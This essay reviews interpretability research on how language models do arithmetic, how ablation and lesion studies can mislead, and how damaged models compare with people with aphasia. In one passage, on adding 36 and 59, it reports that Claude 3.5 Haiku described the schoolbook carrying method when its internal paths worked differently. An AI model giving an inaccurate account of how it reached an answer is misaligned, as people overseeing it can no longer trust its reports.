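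Another mechanism might produce the same curve, so the researchers also examined the network's internal activity. They trained probes, simple programs that learn to read a chosen quantity from that activity. One probe read the correct digit in 95 per cent of cases, including some in which the model wrote a wrong one. The researchers also shifted the activity toward a higher or lower carry. In the example they examined in detail, a small shift changed digits near a threshold, while other digits needed a larger one.

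Wen and colleagues then used probes for the column total and the carry to correct the model's answers, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. In a simpler version of the method, replacing the probe's estimate of the carry with the true carry gave 96.0 per cent, while using the true column total gave only 90.5. The carry was therefore the weak point, as the errors had suggested. But the probe-based correction fixed only about 30 per cent of the wrong digits, so the probes could not always read the right answer from the model's activations.

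### Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication ends in a series of additions, so noisy carries might explain its errors too. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in *Close enough?* with five small models and nearly 17,000 problems. The noisy-carry formula fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplications worse than a flat line did.

The wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average, which suggests that the model estimated the size of the answer well even when it got some digits wrong. Their last digits were also even too often. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so three-quarters of the correct answers were even, and the model may have learned to favour even digits because they are more common.

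The tens digits are harder to explain. When the model got one wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7 per cent of 3,542 cases. Four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity, so chance would give about 44 per cent. The correct tens digits in these cases were odd about as often as even, so the result is not explained by one parity being more common. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, but they have not yet looked inside the model to check. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which got fewer than a third of the problems right and may often have been guessing.

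Some networks get the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, from scratch on four-digit multiplication. After standard training, a network got about 81 per cent of digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers. It soon learned the first digit and the last two, but never learned four of the digits in between. A network with six times as many layers did no better.

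The middle digits are hard because they depend on many pairs of digits. The last digit of the answer depends on a single pair, while the fourth digit from the right depends on four pairs in its own column and, through the carries, on six more. The first digit also depends on the carries, but the leading digits of the two numbers are usually enough to estimate it.

Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the network with standard training, some digits that should have influenced the middle of the answer did not. They then examined a network that had learned from worked examples whose steps they gradually deleted until only the problem and answer remained. It got every test problem right. The attention heads in its first layer brought pairs of digits together, and those in its second layer collected the pairs needed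 for each column.

A third network was trained without worked examples, but it also had to predict the running total for each column. It reached 99 per cent accuracy. This result is better evidence than the pattern of errors alone, because the errors nearly disappeared when the researchers supplied what they thought was missing.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the way the numbers are usually written, in a single line. It argues that if the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication is local, and a network with only 321 adjustable values can learn it. This is compatible with Bai's findings, which concern networks that receive the digits in a line. Neither account rules out long multiplication by an ordinary language model, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 get nearly all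 four-digit products right. Their training may have included something like Bai's worked examples.

### 36 + 59

In 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Its researchers looked for features, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influence one another. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that determines its last digit. A review of Anthropic's technical report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a feature that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If the path that estimates size puts the answer in the nineties, 95 is the only number that fits both.

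When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the two parallel paths do not work that way. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had developed its own way of producing the answer directly. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated. Writing out the carrying before giving the answer would have been more informative, because a model can use what it has already written.

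People can also be wrong about their own methods, but response times can help check what a patient reports. DRC said that he sometimes counted, and his slow answers were consistent with that. A standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy sum as for a hard one if each answer is a single token, so timing would not have exposed the mistake in Claude's explanation.

### Helices and heuristics

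Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offered a geometric account of how a model can represent both the size of a number and its last digit. They studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that a model's internal activity for a number a is well described by a straight line, which follows the size of a, and several circles with coordinates

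cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

All numbers that end in the same digit share a position on the circle with T = 10. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix.

They proposed that the models add by rotating around these circles, as one adds hours on a clock. To add 36 and 59, a model would move nine places on from 6 on the circle of ten, reaching 5, and 59 places on from 36 on the circle of a hundred, reaching 95. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity impaired addition about as much as removing all the activity at that point.

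The circles seem to be needed for precision. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using only the straight line that best fitted GPT-J's activity, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, even though the fit was nearly perfect. GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right.

Failing to carry does not seem to explain GPT-J's errors in addition. When the model gave a wrong number, its answer was 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent. A missed carry would make an answer 10 too low. If missed carries were the cause, these errors should have been more common when the last digits of the two numbers added up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

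They looked instead at the final stage, where the network converts the helix into an answer. This stage favours answers at intervals of ten, so when the right answer is 95, it also favours 85 and 105. It was reasonable to guess that the network had made a carrying error. That was the cause in Qwen3-4B, but in GPT-J a similar error probably arose after the addition.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in similar models as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons, the network's units, respond to simple patterns such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the model's score for answers that fit its pattern. For 226 − 68, no single neuron needs to identify 158, because many neurons each add a little to its score. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent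 of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a heuristic that the researchers had defined.

If this account is right, ablating the neurons for one heuristic should mainly harm the problems to which it applies. Accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still answered most of the affected problems correctly, partly because other heuristics supported the right answer. In a second experiment, ablating neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more harm than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

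Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, contrary to what the researchers had suspected, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This is a weaker explanation than Kantamneni and Tegmark's because it does not predict which wrong answer the model will give.

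The two accounts are mostly compatible, because one describes how a model represents numbers and the other describes what its neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers could take its input from the circle with T = 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95, and neurons like those in the bag of heuristics might perform it.

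The accounts do conflict over whether the models use a single general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods, and their evidence for it was weakest in Llama, the model family Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied. A stronger test would be to damage the rotation and see whether errors increase equally across all sums or only in those that match certain patterns.

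Other studies support parts of both accounts. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of an answer by intervening on that digit's group. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) mentions rival proposals that models represent numbers on a line or on circles, and the helix includes both.

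*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that different families of models represent numbers in such similar wave-like patterns that the representations are largely interchangeable. It also reports that strengthening these patterns can reduce errors. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) identifies an exception, OLMo 2 32B. Researchers therefore cannot assume that all models represent numbers this way, even when the models learn from similar text.

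### Is arithmetic memorised?

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is more general than a memorised sum but much narrower than a rule for subtraction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) were trying to remove memorised text from the model OLMo 2 7B when they found evidence that arithmetic depends on such narrow mechanisms, which they report in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

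Merullo and colleagues estimated how much a language model's predictions would worsen, averaged over a large sample of text, if its weights shifted slightly in various directions. A shift that disrupts a skill used in many texts has a clear average effect, while one that disrupts only a single memorised passage has hardly any, because it doesn't affect the other texts. When they removed the components of the weights with the smallest average effects, the model recited far less memorised text. It also became consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and answer factual questions when given the information.

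This dissociation runs in only one direction, so it could be a resource artefact. Arithmetic demands exact answers, and a slight loss of precision might spoil a sum without affecting a logical argument. Merullo and colleagues have some evidence against this, because the tasks that suffered most had relied most on the removed components. A different edit that harmed reasoning and spared arithmetic would be stronger evidence.

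Even then, the result would not mean that the model had memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic uses specialised parts of the weights whether or not the model has memorised the problem, which fits the bag-of-heuristics account.

### Are these errors like people's?

The clearest resemblance between language models and people is that both can get the approximate size of an answer right and the exact answer wrong. DRC and BRI could both estimate answers but had trouble recalling exact ones. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were also close to the right ones, and Claude has a separate path for approximate size. But people and models seem to find exact answers differently. People probably recall "three times three, nine" as a whole, while Claude's other path supplies only the last digit.

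The model that Merullo and colleagues edited also resembles BOO, because both became worse at arithmetic and at reciting memorised text. BOO's injury may have impaired both abilities simply because it damaged neighbouring tissue. Proximity can't explain the model's losses, because the researchers chose what to remove by its effect on predictions, not its location. But they removed whatever had a small average effect, so recitation and arithmetic may have only their reliance on narrow mechanisms in common.

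Language models can misalign digits as people do, but the cause seems to be different. Patient 1373 misplaced the second row of long multiplications because he had lost part of the written procedure. GPT-5 also misaligned digits. It reads long numbers in groups of three digits, with one or two left over at the end unless the number of digits is a multiple of three, and Bie and colleagues found that it was significantly more accurate when none were left over. Nothing in 1373's errors suggests that grouping caused them.

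It is less clear whether models tend to make operand errors, such as 56 for 6 × 8, as people do. Bolton and colleagues included all 81 multiplications of the digits 1 to 9, but they analysed the errors digit by digit. To compare a model with MW or PS, researchers would need to classify its whole answers. The best current models probably make too few mistakes on such easy problems for this comparison, unless researchers first switch off part of the network.

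## Why can switching off parts of a machine mislead about how it works?

One way to judge how far to trust evidence from ablation is to try the method on a machine whose design engineers already know.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early Atari video games. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the machine could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is probably off by one.)

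### The Donkey Kong transistor

Suppose that disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders. A researcher who knew nothing about chips would have a double dissociation, and might conclude that each game has its own transistor. But transistors form simple circuits that any program can use, such as one that adds two binary digits and passes on any carry. Disabling a transistor may stop only Donkey Kong because the other two games tested don't use its circuit while they start up, though a fourth game might.

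The error came largely from the choice of behaviours. Starting a game involves many different operations, so it is hard to tell from a failure which one went wrong. Jonas and Kording also counted a game as working if the processor drew the first frame, so they would have missed any damage that showed up later. They suggest the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

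The type of damage also matters. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on rather than removing it. Holding the same transistor off might have stopped different games, just as different faults in one gate had different effects in Chater and Ganis's circuit.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He said that brains have far more redundancy than chips, with circuits that can take over when others fail. But redundancy makes single lesions harder to interpret, so this point does little to defend the method. His stronger objection was that a chip can run any program, while a brain stores what it has learned in its own connections. Some brain tissue may well be specialised for reading in a way that no transistor could have been for Donkey Kong.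 The chip therefore shows that lesions can mislead, but it is a poor guide to how often they mislead in brains.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed trained networks as a better test of these tools than a chip. Trained networks are more like brains, and nobody knows beforehand how they work, so researchers cannot steer the analysis towards an answer they already have.

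In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a small network that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing neuron 0 and its 11 connections hardly changed the score. But cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion. Without the loop, the neuron presumably sent the wrong signals, which can do more harm than sending none.

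Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations and averaged each part's effect, a measure called the Shapley value. For example, if either of two units can do a job worth 10 points, removing one has no effect if the other is still there but loses 10 points if the other is already gone, so each has a value of 5. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. They also found a handful of pairs in which a second lesion restored the performance that the first had disrupted.

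### Compensation in the same run

A person may take months to compensate for a brain injury, but a network can partly compensate for an ablation in the same run, without any learning. Researchers call this effect in networks self-repair. Suppose a part adds 3 units to the score of the right answer, and when a researcher removes it, later parts add 2 more than usual. The score falls by only 1, so the part seems to matter a third as much as it does.

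McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested ablation in a language model with 7 billion adjustable values, using questions such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They calculated how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer had directly added, even though ablation also removes some of the input to later layers, which should make the fall larger. In one example, when they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more.

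*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another. It reports that many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B and other models show self-repair, but imperfectly, so switching off a head still has a small effect.

Redundancy can hide the backups as well. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and three of them are mainly responsible for the final step in completing a sentence like "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Researchers had already identified eight other heads as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking placed a backup above another head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Scoring the heads again with the three main ones already removed raised the figure to 94 per cent.

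Some apparent repair comes from parts that normally oppose the main one, rather than from backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally lower the score of the right name and lower it less when the main heads are gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of opposition is already present in the intact network and is not a response to damage. If the main part adds 3 and an opposing part subtracts 2, removing the main part also stops the subtraction, so the net loss is again 1.

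Reducing the main part gradually can distinguish the two mechanisms. At half strength, the main part adds 1.5 instead of 3. A proportional counterweight then subtracts 1 instead of 2, so the score falls by only 0.5. A backup that turns on only when the main part is completely off stays inactive, so the score falls by 1.5, more than it does after complete removal.

### What replaces the missing part

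Ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is. Later parts of the network still need a value in place of the missing output. Zero ablation supplies a zero, mean ablation the part's average output, and resample ablation the part's output for a different input.

Suppose a unit's output varies between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. Mean ablation replaces the output with 10, a change of at most 1, but zero ablation replaces it with 0, a change of at least 9. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If later parts of the network always received about 10 during training, a zero is far outside the range they were trained on. They may fail for that reason alone, even if the variation carried no useful information.

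Sudden silencing can have a similar effect in animals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted a zebra finch's song, while birds with permanent damage to that region recovered. The sudden loss had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region's signals.

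Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, compared several replacements for the contents of registers in networks that process images. Registers are four extra slots that do not correspond to any part of the picture. The table shows the results for DINOv3. In the table, segmentation means marking out the objects in a picture.

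| Contents of the registers | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Average values | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise with the usual mean and spread | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Values from other pictures | 62.0% | 78.6% |

A researcher who tried only zeros would conclude that the registers hold vital information about the picture. The other replacements suggest that the network needs plausible values there, but not the values for that particular picture. Mean ablation, which replaces values with their average, can detect vital information. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to the slot that summarises the whole picture, classification accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories.

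Resample ablation has its own risks, because the new values carry information about another input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites evidence that swapping in activity can change behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. A method for finding important parts may also succeed with only one type of ablation. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some methods that did well with swapped-in activity did much worse with zeros. The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter, though. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights with their overall average was much like replacing them with zeros, because the average was close to zero.

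### Units that do several jobs

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. The table shows how two units could represent three features.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Strength without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.75 |

The network reads a feature's strength by multiplying each unit's activity by the number in that feature's row and adding the results. When only one feature is present and both units work, its strength is about 1. If each task needs a strength of at least 0.6, removing unit 1 stops only the task that uses A. Unit 1 also responds most strongly to A, so it would pass a test of selectivity, although it helps to represent all three features. The pass mark hides unit 1's role in representing the other two features, much as it hid the units' shared roles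 in the two-unit system that produced a double dissociation.

Selectivity is a weak guide to function for other reasons too. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity was closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel, although they knew these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which selectivity mattered far less than neuroscientists had assumed and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

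Switching off one unit at a time can also miss a feature that is spread over many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating single units with an identifiable role hardly changed a language model's predictions. It recommends removing the feature's pattern from every unit that carries it.

### Cutoffs that create modules

Suppose ten units all contribute to two tasks. Unit 1 has an importance of 10 for Task I and 1 for Task II, unit 2 has 9 and 2, and so on down to unit 10, which has 1 and 10. Importance shifts gradually from one task to the other, with no boundary between units. But a researcher who selects the three most important units for each task gets units 1 to 3 and units 8 to 10, which look like separate modules. If the researcher selects the top seven instead, the two sets share four units.

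Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that real results depend heavily on such choices. They looked for circuits, the sets of parts responsible for a task, in five language models across six tasks. They took the top 10 per cent of parts for each example, then kept those that appeared in at least half the examples.

Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but by 29.4 points more when the parts were single neurons. The same models therefore look specialised only at the smaller scale. But the neurons that recurred across examples typically made up 3.9 per cent of the circuit for any one example, whereas recurring heads and blocks made up 88.6 per cent. Requiring a neuron to appear in 85 per cent of examples left almost none.

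The circuit found also depends on the method used to rank the parts. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits on a scale where 1 means identical. For the larger parts, the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Better tests

Almost any large lesion will do some harm, so researchers need to compare it with a random lesion of the same size. Li and Subramani matched the type of part as well, and calculated

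necessity = (accuracy after random lesion − accuracy after circuit lesion) / intact accuracy

If these accuracies are 70, 30 and 80 per cent, the necessity is 0.5. The circuits of larger parts for Boolean logic recurred reliably across examples but had low necessity. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) applies the same idea to heart scans. A blacked-out region would itself be a signal to the network, so the method fills the region with texture from elsewhere in the scan and compares the effect with that of altering another area of the same size.

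Researchers can also restore a part's normal activity in a network that is failing. If either of two parts is enough for a task, removing one leaves the ability intact, and restoring one to a network that lacks both brings the ability back. If the task needs both parts, removing either one ends the ability, and restoring only one to a network that lacks both does not bring it back. By doing both experiments, researchers can therefore tell parts that back each other up from parts that work together.

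Damaging a part in several steps guards against resource artefacts, because a single level of damage may happen to stop one task but not the other. Testing tasks that played no role in choosing the parts helps to avoid false signs of specialisation, as with the Donkey Kong transistor. In Li and Subramani's study, ablating the larger parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks. Those parts are good candidates for specialisation, but other tasks use them too.

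Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. For the second, they recommend stating the operation the part is thought to perform and predicting what should change without it. Suppose a researcher thinks that a transistor in the 6502 helps to pass on the carry from the last binary digit. A fault that blocks the carry should then make the chip answer 0 to 1 + 1, which is 01 + 01 in binary, but still answer 3 to 2 + 1, which is 10 + 01 and needs no carry. The researcher could not predict either answer from the hypothesis that the transistor is for Donkey Kong.

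## What happens when language models are damaged and tested like patients?

Researchers can give a language model many of the tests they give to people, which makes it a much richer subject for neuropsychology than a chip or a network that plays one game. In 2026, some groups ablated the parts a model uses for one ability and checked which other abilities survived. Others damaged a model until its language broke down, then compared the result with aphasia.

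### Do language models develop modules?

Brain scans of healthy people suggest that partly separate networks handle language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about physical objects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models develop the same division without being designed to. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

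To find out exactly how much a neuron matters to 86 + 15, a researcher could replace its activity with its activity on 86 + 16, and see how far the model's preference shifts from 101 to 102. But each model has more than a million neurons, and each would need its own run. Han and colleagues instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

score = (activity on original − activity on alternative) × gradient

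The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. If a neuron's activity is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it responds identically to both versions or has no influence on the answer. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

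The formula assumes that a neuron's effect grows linearly. If the effect levels off, the true figure might be 0.2 instead of 0.4. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which applied the method to connections between parts, found a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about double the exact effects. The errors can also be very uneven. In one test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80 per cent of the error to four components. Such errors would put some wrong neurons in each set, but they are more likely to blur a division between domains than to create one.

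Han and colleagues compared the sets of top neurons for two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 229 and two in different domains about 58, while two random sets would share about one. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce. Tasks in the same domain still differ in more than three-quarters of their top neurons, so any modules here are not fixed groups of neurons that every task in a domain uses.

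The researchers then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they did not. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and 0.5 on everything else, while ablating the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4. This double dissociation meets the crossover condition, so it is not a resource artefact. Social reasoning had the smallest within-domain loss, 7.9 points, and the difference between this and the cross-domain losses was not statistically significant.

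The size of these losses depends on what replaced the neurons' activity. Han and colleagues replaced it with values from the alternative version of the problem, which push the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried average values. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons ablated | Swapped values, same domain | Swapped values, other domains | Average values, same domain | Average values, other domains |
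|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The pattern remains when the neurons are set to their average values, but the losses are much smaller. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects misleading signals rather than the loss of something the model needs. Self-repair may also hide part of the neurons' importance.

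The degree of specialisation also depends on the cutoff. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. Some of this decline is inevitable because larger sets overlap more by chance, but it also suggests that specialisation is concentrated in the most influential neurons. Han and colleagues examined only neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. Li and Subramani had found hardly any specialisation when they examined whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. One likely reason is that a few general-purpose blocks serve every task. In one Llama model, feed-forward blocks made up about 4 per cent of the parts but as much as 41 per cent of a circuit.

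The choice of tasks probably contributed as well. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, and most of the arithmetic tasks appear twice, once in symbols and once in words. These near-copies raise the average overlap within a domain. Formal reasoning also accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within domains, and it showed the largest losses. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Near-copies cannot fully explain the results, because arithmetic and computer code also shared more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning did. But some of the code problems have numbers as answers, and the researchers measured the neurons just before the model answered, so some of the shared neurons may only help to produce a number.

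Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain the groups. An algorithm that sorted the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Sorting the tasks by the similarity of their prompts scored 0.39 at best. This is good evidence that wording alone doesn't explain the groups. However, the researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, so the result doesn't show that four is the right number.

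They also ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model. It got 77 per cent of the language problems right but only 3 to 9 per cent in the other three domains, where chance was 25 per cent, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those kinds from one another. The tasks therefore do not produce the full pattern in every network. But GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models, and 0.1 per cent of its neurons is about 37. Testing one large model at several stages of its training would keep size and design constant while its abilities improved.

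Han and colleagues conclude that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, and that it can arise without the brain's need to save energy. Their results support specialisation among the most influential neurons in these models. The resemblance to the brain is less certain, because they assigned tasks to domains partly by judgement, and many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. Adding other tasks might also blur the boundaries between domains. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that, in 20 models, ablating units linked to reasoning about other minds also impaired pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Han and colleagues did not test pragmatics, so their results do not show whether it belongs with language or with social reasoning.

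### Damage that resembles aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia typically speak with effort and leave out grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce both speech patterns in two related models. One was a standard "dense" model, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through eight of the 64 small networks, or experts, in each layer. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) had already proposed damaging such experts to simulate aphasia.

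Wang and colleagues trained the models on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia and ranked the models' parts by how much they contributed to learning each style. They then overwrote the top 0.5 to 2 per cent with random values and gave the damaged models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. These lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size.

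That is evidence that the chosen parts matter for language, but the score measures only the overall severity of aphasia, not its type. In the dense model, the "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions had similar scores. In the mixture-of-experts model, the "Wernicke" lesions did more harm, but this is only a difference in severity. The direct evidence for separate types comes from the answers to a single prompt, "How are you today?" The mixture-of-experts model with a "Broca" lesion answered "Yes", and the dense model with a "Wernicke" lesion answered "You are not an AI model."

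A classifier also assigned 80 to 95 per cent of outputs to the intended type of aphasia, but those outputs came from models that had learned to imitate patients, not from models with lesions. Removing a part that helps a model imitate Broca's aphasia would not necessarily cause the aphasia, and might only make the imitation worse.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues compared symptoms in much more detail. They damaged five models, each with about a billion parameters, by setting some or all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. They collected 112,426 outputs from the damaged models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms of aphasia. It also checked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with aphasia and healthy speakers, for the same symptoms.

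| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Repetition loops were four times as common in the models as in the patients, but every symptom should have been rarer if the models had simply been less badly damaged. Part of this difference arises because the models always chose the likeliest next token, which encourages loops. The scoring is another weak point, since a second automatic scorer agreed about broad patterns but not always about individual symptoms.

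Human experts labelled a smaller set of 306 human texts and 255 from models. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the models' texts. Fifty of the human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, and none of the models' texts did. Roll and colleagues infer that the types reflect the organisation of the human brain rather than something inherent in language. The explanation may be partly anatomical, since one blocked artery can damage several areas of the brain, which has no counterpart in models. The absence of the classical types from the models' texts is therefore good evidence that the lesions did not reproduce aphasia, but weaker evidence that people and models process language differently.

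Roll and colleagues did find that symptoms depended partly on which component was damaged and in which layer. Damage to the feed-forward blocks more often made the output vague or formulaic, while damage to attention caused relatively more trouble with fluency and the sounds of words. This difference was small but consistent across models. Lesions in early layers caused most of the problems with grammar, and lesions in the last 30 per cent of layers had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a component in one layer produced no detectable symptoms, so larger models may need several lesions at once to show symptoms.

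### When the judge also guides the search

If random or loosely chosen lesions rarely produce a recognisable type of aphasia, researchers can search for lesions that do. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search. The researchers trained a classifier to sort texts into normal speech, three groups of aphasia and "model scrambles", nonsense that only a damaged model produces. The classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time on new transcripts.

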